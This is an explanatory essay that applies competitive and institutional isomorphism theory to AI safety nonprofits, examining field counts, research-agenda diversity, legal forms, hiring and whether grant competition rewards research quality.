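# Why AI safety nonprofits resemble each other: competitive and institutional isomorphism compared

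## What do competitive and institutional isomorphism mean?

Competitive and institutional isomorphism are two explanations from the sociology of organizations for why organizations in the same line of work come to resemble each other. In competitive isomorphism, some ways of working are better than others, and organizations that lack them shrink, close or catch up. In institutional isomorphism, organizations adopt what their funders, peers and professions regard as proper, whether or not it improves the work. Sociologists developed both ideas with firms, schools, hospitals and public agencies in mind. AI safety nonprofits are charities and similar bodies, funded mainly by grants, that do or support research or policy work on the risks of advanced AI. Observers often remark that they look alike in what they study, how they organize themselves and how they present their work, which raises the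 same question about them.

Competitive and institutional isomorphism can produce the same similarities. Suppose ten nonprofits each run a three-month fellowship for new researchers. Perhaps fellowships are the best way to find talent, and the nonprofits without one could not hire and folded. Or perhaps a large funder likes fellowships, most of the directors were once fellows themselves, and a nonprofit without a fellowship would have to justify not having one. Counting fellowships can't distinguish these explanations. That would require finding out when each fellowship began and who wanted it, and tracking down the organizations that didn't run one.

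### Fields, isomorphism and legitimacy

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked what makes organizations so similar, and most later research uses their vocabulary. They studied whole organizational fields. A field is the set of organizations in one recognized area of activity, including producers, their key suppliers, the users of what they make and the agencies that regulate them. For a charity, the most important suppliers are usually its funders.

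A field is therefore wider than an industry. Heugens and Lander (2007) explain why this matters in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, a statistical synthesis of earlier research. An analyst can study competitive isomorphism by looking only at rivals in one industry, because efficiency alone explains the similarity. Institutional pressure comes from a much broader group of onlookers, most of whom are not rivals.

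Isomorphism means "sameness of form". DiMaggio and Powell took the term from Amos Hawley, a sociologist who applied ecological ideas to human communities. Hawley used it for a constraining process that makes a unit in a population resemble other units that face the same environmental conditions. This process takes time. Ten organizations that look alike today may have looked alike on the day they opened, in which case they haven't converged, because convergence is a fall over time in the differences among them. The process also depends on the environment. Organizations come to resemble their neighbors because each adapts to the same surroundings, so two nonprofits with the same mission but different funders and regulators need not become alike.

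Heugens and Lander use the last basic term, legitimacy, to mean being seen as appropriate or desirable given existing norms, beliefs and expectations. Legitimacy depends on what an audience thinks, so a nonprofit's legitimacy with funders may not match the quality of its research.

### Competitive isomorphism

Michael Hannan and John Freeman turned Hawley's ecology into a theory of competition among organizations. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they doubted that adaptation explains most of the variety among organizations, because organizations are so hard to change. They accepted the view, held by most writers of the time, that managers look for threats and opportunities around them, choose a response and reshape the organization to fit.

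Hannan and Freeman give both internal and external reasons why organizations struggle to change. An organization has spent money on equipment and specialized staff that it cannot easily use for anything else. Its leaders know only part of what goes on inside it. Any reorganization moves resources between departments, so the losers object at once, while the benefits arrive slowly and go to no one in particular. Once people have agreed on what an organization is for, they also stop considering some options. Few research universities that are losing students, for example, think seriously about giving up teaching. Outside the organization, laws make it hard to enter or leave an activity, and good information about a changing environment is most expensive when the environment is least stable. Hannan and Freeman also count legitimacy as an external constraint. A public university that dropped its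 undergraduate programs might be adapting sensibly but would still lose much of its public support.

If this is right, a population of organizations changes mainly through selection. Organizations whose structure fits badly fail, new ones with a different structure enter, and the population grows more uniform even though no individual organization has changed. Under adaptation, the same organizations remain but change their practices. The distinction depends on the level of analysis, as Hannan and Freeman concede in a footnote, since an industry can "adapt" through the failure of some of its firms. If the unit is the individual organization, though, telling selection from adaptation is fairly straightforward in principle and requires a list of which organizations closed and which opened.

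Heugens and Lander describe competitive isomorphism as the spread of features that make organizations more efficient, for example by cutting waste or the cost of doing business with others. As the term is now used, it covers both directors adopting a rival's method because it is better and organizations closing because they lack that method. Both processes require some penalty for doing worse. Without one, an organization can keep using a bad method indefinitely, and its director has no pressing reason to look at what rivals are doing.

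Hannan and Freeman raised another difficulty, which they called the problem of collective rationality. A strategy that makes sense for one organization may stop making sense when many follow it. For example, the first fellowship for AI safety researchers in a city can choose from all the applicants, but the tenth has to choose from those who are left, even if the format works well.

### When competition drives rivals apart

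Competition can also make organizations differ, which the phrase "competitive isomorphism" tends to hide. Organizations compete when they rely on the same resources. Organizational ecologists describe this as "niche overlap", as *Competition and Cooperation* explains, where a niche is roughly the range of resources and conditions on which an organization can survive. The more two niches overlap, the worse it is for both organizations. One may fail, or one may switch to other resources. This idea, called competitive exclusion, comes from biology and predicts that the organizations in a field will spread out across different niches.

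*Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, an empirical study, compares the competitive prediction with the institutional one. The institutional prediction is that organizations imitate each other and grow alike when they are uncertain about what counts as legitimate. The competitive prediction is that organizations push each other to become different when they want the same resources. The study also criticizes decades of research for tending to confirm one prediction or the other while hardly noticing that they conflict.

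So competition among these nonprofits does not by itself predict that they will be similar. It pushes rivals to adopt whatever they all need to survive, but to differ where similarity would leave them sharing the same customers or funders. Nearly all the restaurants on one street take cards, because those that refuse lose customers, but few offer identical menus, because they would have to split the same customers. Competition among grant-funded nonprofits might therefore produce similar bookkeeping but rather different research agendas. If their agendas are similar too, competition does not easily explain it, unless one line of research is so much better than the rest that it is worth pursuing despite the crowding.

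The number of organizations matters as well. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) sets out a model in which legitimacy has more effect at first and competition has more effect later. While organizations of some type are rare, each new one makes the type more familiar, so more people found them and fewer of them fail. As the numbers grow, each new organization adds little familiarity but still takes a share of the resources, so foundings fall and failures rise. On this model, a field of a dozen organizations would probably face different pressures from a field of several hundred. The model also shows that ecologists never excluded legitimacy from their theory, despite the textbook contrast between the two schools.

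*Competition and Cooperation* argues that the balance between rivalry and cooperation among similar organizations depends more on how the people in them perceive and categorize each other than on their objective relation to resources. Two charities that apply to the same foundation are rivals by the ecologist's measure, but their staff may see each other as colleagues, sharing drafts and passing on job applicants. Shared funding is therefore not enough to show that exclusion operates in a field whose members think of themselves as being on the same side.

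### Institutional isomorphism

The institutional explanation also dates from 1977. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organizations have so much formal structure (departments, job titles, programs, written policies) if it does so little to coordinate work. Earlier theorists had treated formal structure as the most effective way to coordinate complicated work, but researchers kept finding that it had little to do with the daily work. Staff broke the rules, decisions weren't carried out, and inspections were too vague to control anything.

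Meyer and Rowan's answer was that organizations gain legitimacy from their structure. Modern societies contain ready-made ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a safety program, and certified professionals. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in the case at hand, though they may well be true. One of their examples is the econometric analysis that "no one may read, understand, or believe". It still helps a company with its investors, and if the company's plan fails, the managers can use the analysis to show that they acted prudently.

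Conformity gives an organization legitimacy, legitimacy brings it resources, and resources help it survive. Efficiency also helps it survive, but separately. An organization that invents an unusual structure therefore loses legitimacy, even if the structure works well. Because the accepted forms often get in the way of the work, organizations tend to adopt them but carry on much as before, which sociologists call decoupling. For example, a nonprofit might publish an evaluation policy because funders expect one, but choose its projects exactly as it did the year before.

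In this account, organizations that conform do survive better, so the word "competitive" can mislead. A nonprofit that wins grant after grant because its proposals look right has beaten its rivals, but the resemblance that results is institutional. Isomorphism is competitive only when a practice wins out because it makes the work more effective. We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart just from a record of which organizations survived. We also need to know why funders chose the organizations they did, and it is hard to know what competition for grants actually rewards.

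Meyer and Rowan thought both explanations could hold. Every organization has to get some work done and give an acceptable account of itself, and the balance depends largely on how easily outsiders can judge its output. Where they can judge it easily, a market often develops, customers gain the power to inspect what they buy, and efficiency often decides who succeeds. Meyer and Rowan put schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units at the other extreme, because their methods vary and their output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but Meyer and Rowan remark that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate in court.

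They also saw that the two processes can overlap. A practice that proved effective in one place can become a rule, and other organizations then face pressure from laws, schools and public opinion to adopt it whether or not it works for them. Powerful organizations also try to get their own procedures written into the rules that everyone else must follow. A practice may therefore spread at first because it works and later because organizations are pressured or required to adopt it.

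DiMaggio and Powell extended this argument to whole fields and asked how the pressure reaches the organizations in them. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced the marketplace as the main force behind bureaucracy. They also argued that, paradoxically, once a field has formed, people who rationally try to change their organizations make them more alike. They called the three routes by which this happens coercive, mimetic and normative.

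Coercive pressure on an organization comes from other organizations it depends on and from the expectations of the wider society. It doesn't have to involve an order. DiMaggio and Powell mention urban neighborhood groups, many of them committed to participatory democracy, that built hierarchies to win support from hierarchical donors. Heugens and Lander note that researchers usually measure this pressure either as dependence on someone else's resources or as the force of law.

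Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When goals are ambiguous, or it is unclear which methods lead to which results, copying an organization that seems successful is an easy way to decide what to do. DiMaggio and Powell's example is a large public television station that reorganized itself into divisions, as big companies had done. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some services were now duplicated. They reorganized anyway because they expected the business firms they dealt with to see the change as a sign that the station had become more businesslike.

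Normative pressure comes from shared professional training and networks. For example, a nonprofit hospital might recruit its administrators from a few graduate programs in health management. The new administrators set up a particular committee because they learned in graduate school that a well-run hospital has one, and because the peers they meet at conferences have one too. Nobody orders them to do it, and they may never have looked at the hospital across town.

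DiMaggio and Powell warned that these routes are analytic categories that observers cannot always separate in practice. In their television station example, the executives were copying large companies, which is mimetic, but they were also courting firms that helped pay for the station's programs, which is close to coercion. DiMaggio and Powell thought the routes tend to arise under different conditions and may have different results, so the distinction is worth keeping even when the evidence doesn't clearly separate them.

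DiMaggio and Powell thought the competitive explanation was most relevant to fields with free and open competition, and allowed that it might account for the early adoption of an innovation. They found it inadequate as a general picture because organizations compete for political power and legitimacy as well as for customers and resources. Their paper then leaves competition aside. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that this was deliberate, because they wanted an alternative to market explanations. Many readers took them to be claiming that fields generally converge, which in Beckert's view they never intended.

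Beckert argues that coercion, professional influence, imitation and competition can each make organizations more or less alike, depending on the conditions. Colonial powers had the means to impose their own institutions on the territories they ruled, but often deliberately kept the local ones different, for instance by denying political rights to colonial subjects. Similarly, a dominant foundation can probably use its funding to make grantees resemble its favorite, but it can also use it to keep them different, so we need to know what it wants before we expect similarity.

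### AI safety nonprofits

AI safety nonprofits work on the risk that advanced AI systems will cause severe harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. They mostly produce knowledge and trained people. They publish papers on how to make AI models do what their developers intend, test whether models can do something dangerous, write proposals for legislators, and run courses and fellowships. For example, METR measures what the most advanced models can do, and MATS pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers. Philanthropy pays for most of this work. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long been the largest grantmaker. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller funds and individual donors also contribute, and some organizations earn money from governments or companies.

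The work of AI safety nonprofits should benefit more or less everyone, including people not yet born, but these beneficiaries do not buy it. They have little reason to, since a discovery that makes AI safer also protects people who did not pay for it. They would also struggle to tell good work from bad. Someone who buys a bad car finds out by driving it, but someone protected by good safety research sees only that no disaster happened, which they would also see if the research had been useless and the danger small. So these nonprofits do not face an ordinary market test, in which users can judge the quality of the work and pay accordingly. Grantmakers decide on the public's behalf, and they have to judge research whose value may stay unclear for years. That puts these nonprofits near the end of Meyer and Rowan's range that includes schools and research units, and some way from the open competition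 where DiMaggio and Powell thought the competitive explanation fit best. But the nonprofits do compete for grants and for a limited supply of researchers. The competitive explanation could still hold for them if better work brings in more money or better staff by some route other than a paying public.

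## How alike are AI safety nonprofits, and have they become more alike?

A public list of AI safety organizations suggests that they covered a wider range of research agendas in 2025 than in 2020. This is evidence against convergence, though the list can't show whether the older organizations changed what they do. The evidence on legal form, staff and type of output is mostly impressions and data from single points in time, which can show that organizations are alike today but not that they have become more alike.

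### Measuring convergence

To measure convergence, we sort organizations into categories at two dates and check whether they have bunched together. A common tool is the sum of squared shares, which economists use to measure market concentration. We square each category's share of the organizations and add up the results. The sum is 1 if every organization falls in the same category, and it shrinks as they spread out. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally large categories that would produce the same sum.

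Suppose twenty nonprofits work on four research agendas, five on each. Each agenda has a 25% share, so the squared shares sum to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the effective number of agendas is 1/0.25 = 4. Some years later the shares are 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The squared shares now sum to 0.3025 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.39, and the effective number is 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All four agendas still exist, but the field is as concentrated as one with between two and three agendas of equal size.

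If these are the same twenty nonprofits, at least six of them must have switched agendas. But the effective number can fall just as far without any organization changing. Suppose the original twenty keep their agendas and fifteen new nonprofits open, all on the first agenda. The agendas now have 20, 5, 5 and 5 organizations, so the sum is again 0.39 and the effective number about 2.6. To tell these cases apart, we have to follow the original twenty separately. In the second case, their own effective number is still 4. We would then need to explain why fifteen founders made the same choice, or why only founders who made that choice got funded, rather than why directors abandon their research programs.

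The choice of categories can also make organizations look more alike. If an analyst puts two of the four equal agendas under one heading, the shares become 50, 25 and 25%, and the effective number drops from 4 to 2.7 even though no organization has changed its work. A comparison over time therefore needs the same headings at both dates, and it should be repeated with finer headings to see whether the result holds.

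### Which organizations count?

The most useful counts come from one author's two estimates of the field's size. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that about 300 full-time-equivalent staff worked in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, in 67 active technical organizations and 49 non-technical ones.

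Neither count is limited to nonprofits. The 2025 list includes safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, university research groups, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The author found organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites, so the numbers could be quite inaccurate. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 technical staff, but a researcher there commented that the center had about 18.

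Definitions also shifted between the two counts. The author counted about 5 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, in 2022 and 25 in 2025. One of the center's staff replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about 6, did work relevant to the governance of very advanced AI. Nearly all of the center's apparent growth may therefore come from a looser definition.

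Nonprofits make up very little of the field when it is defined more widely. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, found that Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most AI safety articles. A trend in that literature as a whole might therefore be very weak evidence about the grant-funded nonprofits.

A better count may come from MATS, a fellowship program that paid a contractor in spring 2026 to find every AI safety organization and estimate its headcount and spending. MATS was expected to publish the results in a formal report later that year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) omit the figures and give personal impressions of some of the odder organizations found.

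### Research agendas

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* assigns each technical organization to one of 17 categories, including interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model), AI control (getting useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to cause harm) and agent foundations (the mathematics of idealized agents). It also lists the years organizations opened and closed, so we can apply the measure to the field as it stood at earlier dates. The published table has 66 active technical organizations, one fewer than the count in the text.

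| Date | Active technical organizations | Share of the largest category | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 16 | 44% | 3.3 |
| End of 2022 | 39 | 36% | 4.9 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 23% | 7.4 |

By this measure the field became more varied. The largest category at every date is a miscellaneous one, but the measure still rises without it, from 2.8 in 2020 to 7.1 in 2025. Weighting organizations by staff size lowers the full 2025 figure from 7.4 to 5.3, because a few large organizations dominate some categories.

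Part of the rise comes from growth in the number of organizations. Sixteen organizations can't fill seventeen categories, and a larger field is more likely to have at least one organization in each. The list also misses some older organizations. It records only three closures and leaves out Ought, a nonprofit that started out doing alignment research. If other missing groups were pursuing unusual agendas in 2020, the field was more varied then than the table suggests.

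A more serious problem is that the list gives each organization one category for as long as it exists. For example, it puts OpenAI under "LLM safety" from 2016, before large language models existed. The table therefore changes only when organizations open or close, and it would look the same if every older organization had dropped its own projects to work on language models.

Much of the AI safety field seems to have converged on experiments with current AI models while splitting into more specialties within that work. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a database of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, describes a shift around 2020 from abstract theory to experiments on real neural networks. Foundations and strategy made up 67% of the recorded events in 2005–2013 but only 6% in 2024–2026. The exact size of the fall is unreliable because the early figure is based on nine events and the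 database covers recent years much more thoroughly. The direction is easier to believe because it fits individual cases. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, an early center for broad thinking about the risks, closed in 2024. In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main home of agent foundations, moved from technical research to communications and policy.

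New organizations account for much of the visible change. Of the 66 technical organizations, 30 opened in 2023 or later. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 foundings in 2024 alone, against 14 closures or changes of focus at 10 organizations over its entire period. However, it took its new organizations from the 2025 list, so the two sources aren't independent. Its count of only 7 foundings in 2025 may be due more to the list having been compiled in September than to a slump. These records probably exaggerate how much of the change came from new organizations, because a new organization usually launches a website, while an old one can move its researchers to another subject without announcing it.

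The newcomers clustered somewhat. Fifteen of the technical organizations on the list opened in 2024, and six of them work on interpretability, as Goodfire and Transluce do. That resembles the fifteen imaginary founders who all picked the same agenda. But four of the real ones chose the safety of language models, three chose AI security, and the other two chose AI control and provably safe AI, so the field still spread out.

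Research papers also provide evidence about agendas. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify papers accepted by three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The data cover all 55,794 accepted papers except those from the last conference of 2026, which are not yet included. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety and sorted them into 17 subdomains. The four largest are interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) and red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses). Together they contain 73% of the safety papers, and the effective number of subdomains is 6.1.

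Those figures pool all the years, so they don't show a trend. The leading subject changed from adversarial robustness in 2020–2022 to interpretability in 2023, and work on scheming and deception grew from almost nothing. But few of the papers have a visible connection to AI safety organizations. The analysis linked 150 of 954 papers from 2026 to an organization or funder on its list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The list includes companies and universities as well as nonprofits, and the counts are lower bounds because the analysis missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Even so, the subjects of conference papers mostly reflect the choices of people outside the nonprofits.

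How varied the research looks depends heavily on how it is grouped. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual list by Arb Research, sorts a year's papers and posts into about 70 agendas. Applying the measure to its output counts gives an effective number of about 42 agendas, and the largest, which covers assorted attempts to make current models misbehave, has 7% of the outputs. But if all the interpretability agendas are combined into one group and all the agendas on evaluations (tests of what models can or tend to do) into another, those two groups contain half of the outputs. People who say the field does only interpretability and evaluations are exaggerating, but the same data that show its variety also give them some support.

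The list includes a lot of work that few people would call standard, such as six outputs on reproducing the brain circuits behind human social instincts, eight on deriving an AI's values from a kind of social contract, and ten on a mathematical theory of concepts. Its compilers say they mostly capture problems clear enough to write a paper about, which suggests they miss some of the stranger work. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the listed groups, also reported that three titles under its agenda didn't match any real paper or post.

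Earlier editions are of little help in measuring the trend. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, against about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, but according to the project's *Methodology* page, the field grew only about 20% a year and the compilers searched harder. They spent about two hours on each entry, compared with one hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). They also redraw the categories each year, so a change in the number of agendas may only reflect the new categories.

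### Legal and organizational form

There are only impressions of how alike the organizations are in legal form. The counts of organizations don't record whether each one is a charity, a company, a university group or a project inside another organization, so nobody can use them to tell whether one form has become more common.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 66 active technical organizations, 38 of which have five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff. The typical organization in 2025 is therefore a small specialist research group. But new organizations in any field tend to be small, and without staff numbers for the same groups in earlier years, we can't tell whether they have become more alike in size.

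Some founders have moved away from the grant-funded charity. *A genealogy of AI safety* records about $268 million of venture capital in five companies, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire. Investors expect a return, which a charity can't offer. Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety projects, has presented a new organization that is building tools to automate safety research. The new organization's founders made it a for-profit because they believed this would let them expand quickly, and they planned to keep some of the tools private, partly to protect their lead over competitors.

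Ought is still a nonprofit, but according to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, it spun off its main project, a research assistant called Elicit, in September 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there. Elicit raised $22 million in early 2025 at a valuation of $100 million.

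Counting only nonprofits can mislead in cases like this. When unusual work moves from a nonprofit into a company, it drops out of the count, and the remaining work looks more uniform even if no other nonprofit changed. Measuring all the organizations in the field, and treating legal form as one of the variables, avoids this problem.

The notes also describe organizations that are hard to put in any column. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which has no staff and almost no budget, is a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 separate groups, so groups with very different agendas may share much the same administration.

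### Staff and hiring

There is even less evidence on staff. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that organizations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and that this shortage makes organizations extremely selective and keeps promising candidates out. The interviews covered a shared hiring problem, not where each organization's existing staff came from.

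Job advertisements suggest the same thing. The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026, excluding the companies that build the most advanced models. Only 6% (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The eight were those whose job listings a computer could read, and organizations fill many senior roles without advertising. There's no earlier snapshot to show whether they used to hire differently.

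Many researchers seem to pass through the same few programs. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* credits MATS with leading 48 conference papers, the most of any organization, followed by the Quebec institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the method favors fellowships, because it can credit the host program even if the authors mention it only in their acknowledgments. The papers also don't show how many of those fellows later took jobs at nonprofits.

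Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected data on demographics and personality from about 125 alignment researchers. Such a survey can describe the people in the field, but it doesn't by itself show how alike their organizations are. If ten nonprofits each hired half their researchers from one fellowship and half from physics departments, each would have a varied staff, yet all ten would have the same mix. To detect convergence, we'd need to know the make-up of each organization's staff at two dates, which a single survey of individuals doesn't provide.

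The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* give examples of both overlap and variety among the people who work in AI safety. Several people held senior positions at more than one organization, including one person at four. Someone who saw the notes before publication explained that these people were frequent funders who had often ended up in leadership or advisory roles at groups they supported. Impact Academy, by contrast, helps experienced professionals move into AI safety from unrelated careers. The contractor had mostly seen people arrive from programming, straight from their education, or from the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk. If programs like Impact Academy grow, they might make staff backgrounds more varied, but nobody seems to have counted how many people arrive by each route.

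### Types of output

Papers are the easiest output to count, but counting them can make the field look more academic than it is. Conference counts can also make it seem that hardly anyone works on a topic such as AI control. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found nine papers on AI control in eight years of conferences. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which also covers preprints and blog posts, lists 22 outputs on it in a single year.

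Using older data doesn't solve the problem. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older collection, was built mainly by asking safety organizations for their papers and checking the references in review articles. Small organizations answered emails more often than large ones, and there was no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. Differences between that database and a recent web search would partly reflect how the papers were collected.

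Advocacy is the only type of output that shows something like a trend. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 45 non-technical organizations. Of the 21 with founding dates up to 2021, two (10%) are advocacy groups. By 2025, nine of the 45 (20%) were. Most of the additions, including PauseAI and ControlAI, were new organizations, but one was MIRI, an old research institute that took up advocacy. The numbers are small and the paper's labels are rough (some organizations listed under "governance" surely campaign as well), but on this evidence the field's outputs have become a little more varied.

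Outside the research groups, the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe varied organizations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group founded by a former congressman, has 34 employees. The Alliance for Secure AI Action launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025. The Human Line Project collects accounts of people who developed psychosis in connection with AI, and the Buddhism & AI Initiative applies contemplative ideas to AI ethics. The contractor openly expressed doubts about the last two, and many people in the field would probably leave them off a list of AI safety organizations. But if compilers leave out organizations that seem odd to them, the rest will look alike partly because of that selection.

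## What does competition reward when nobody can measure research quality?

Competition among AI safety nonprofits rewards whatever persuades funders to keep paying, and good research is only one of the things that can persuade them. The nonprofits compete for grants, senior researchers, access to unreleased AI models and the attention of policymakers, all of which are scarce. But the competitive explanation for their resemblance holds only if organizations with better methods win often enough to change the make-up of the field.

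In the ecologist's sense, an organization is "fit" if it survives and grows on the resources it can get. These resources include employees, endorsements and knowledge as well as customers (Ingram and Yue, 2008, *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation*). A fit nonprofit gets its grants renewed, hires the people it wants and perhaps inspires imitators. It may also do excellent research, but the definition doesn't require that.

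AI safety nonprofits compete for several resources, and the people who provide them want different things. A foundation wants some sign that its money made a difference. A researcher with two job offers cares about colleagues and salary, and may be a better judge of the research than the foundation is. An AI company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model has to trust them with its secrets, and might prefer testers who won't embarrass it. A legislator's aide wants a short answer quickly. A nonprofit could do well with one of these groups and badly with the rest, but it needs money to pay its staff, so most of what follows is about grants.

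Rivals can also gain together. Ingram and Yue cite American semiconductor companies, which competed for the same customers but set up a joint research consortium. AI safety nonprofits can all benefit when one of them persuades a new donor that the field matters. These shared gains make competition milder and help weak organizations as well as strong ones.

### From good research to the next grant

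Suppose a nonprofit invents a working method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users. For competition to reward the nonprofit, the quality of the work has to show up in something outsiders can see, such as a paper, a demonstration or an AI company's adoption of the method. A grantmaker then has to judge that evidence correctly, and the grantmaker's judgment has to affect whether the nonprofit survives.

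Funders may never find out how good a piece of AI safety research is. A funder of malaria programs can check whether malaria fell where the money went, but AI safety funders have no comparable measure and mostly see papers and citations. Weak research can also look good if it is well written or its topic is fashionable.

The grantmaker may misread the signals because they lack time or expertise, or because the work does or doesn't fit a theory they already hold.

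A favorable opinion may not bring money. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, told the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, that it was doing good work but that Longview's donors couldn't fund every promising policy project. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving recalls regularly seeing proposals that plausibly deserved a grant get rejected or wait too long, mostly because there weren't enough staff to evaluate them. But a nonprofit with large reserves or a loyal private donor can survive a poor review.

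Competition makes nonprofits alike only if funders consistently prefer some practices to others. If funders who couldn't measure research quality chose renewals by tossing a coin, every practice would survive at about the same rate, and none would spread except by luck. Visible practices have an advantage over research quality because a grantmaker who can't judge a nonprofit's research can still see whether it runs a fellowship.

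### A survival curve with several explanations

Suppose 50 of 100 nonprofits use some practice, such as running a fellowship. In each funding round, funders renew 60% of the nonprofits that use it and 40% of those that don't. Nonprofits that lose their funding close, and no new ones open. The ratio of users to non-users therefore grows by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, every round.

| Rounds completed | Users left | Non-users left | Users as a share of survivors |
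|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.8 | 3.2 | 77% |

The fractions are averages. The competitive explanation might account for this. Suppose the practice helps a great deal, so that in any round 75% of the nonprofits that use it do good research, compared with 25% of the others. Suppose also that funders detect quality imperfectly, renewing 70% of the nonprofits that did good research and 30% of those that didn't. The renewal rate is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 for users and 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4 for non-users.

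Now suppose fellowships do nothing for research quality. Half of each group does good research, and funders ignore the research but like fellowships, so they renew 60% of the nonprofits that have one and 40% of those that don't. The table is the same. It would also be the same if fellowships were a distraction, so that only 40% of the nonprofits with one did good research compared with 60% of those without, as long as funders kept the same preference.

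The cases differ in the quality of the research. If the practice works as in the first case, the share of nonprofits doing good research rises from 50% to about 64% after three rounds. It stays at 50% if the practice is useless and falls to about 45% if it is harmful. So we can't use survival data to tell the explanations apart unless someone also measures research quality independently of the funders' opinions, and the problem arose because that is hard to do.

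### Rewarding the signal

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models what can happen when a visible signal of quality determines which research groups prosper. In the simulation, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, most of which are false. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. Laboratories publish their positive results, and those that publish more are more likely to produce new laboratories that inherit their methods, with small random changes.

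Over time, effort fell to the lowest level the model allowed, and false findings became much more common. This happened because careful laboratories published less and left fewer descendants, even though no laboratory cheated or planned to cut corners. When Smaldino and McElreath let laboratories repeat each other's studies and heavily penalized those whose results failed to replicate, the decline slowed but did not stop.

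They also looked for signs of this in real science by collecting 44 reviews, from 1960 to 2011, of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. For small effects the average power was only 0.24, and it had not improved in five decades, despite constant complaints from methodologists. Competition for jobs and grants was intense for much of this period, but evidently it did little to reward high-powered studies, even though researchers agreed they were better.

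The model shows that competition can make organizations alike by spreading a method that is worse at finding the truth. If funders rewarded AI safety nonprofits for the number of conference papers they published, for example, the nonprofits might drift toward projects that reliably produce a paper in six months. The similarity would result from selection, since some nonprofits would lose out, but it would give no reason to think that the surviving methods were effective. The model isn't a forecast for AI safety, though, because a grantmaker can read a nonprofit's papers instead of counting them, and much of the work isn't a search for statistically significant results.

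### How well do expert judges recognize quality?

No one seems to have published a test of how well AI safety grantmakers recognize good research. The closest evidence comes from science agencies, which ask experts to score grant applications. If those experts disagree about which applications are good, their scores can't be very accurate measures of quality.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, and found that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured how far such reviewers agreed before and after meeting in panels, on a scale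 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels on the same applications was −0.05, no better than chance.

This should make us cautious about consensus among AI safety funders. If they talk to each other a lot, their agreement about which nonprofits are good may have the same cause as agreement among panel members.

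Studies of larger samples are less bleak. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of variation in scores that reflects differences among the applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging k independent reviews, each with reliability r, raises reliability to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.25, three reviews give 0.5 and nine give 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. The Norwegian funders used between three and five reviews on average, which gave them reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65.

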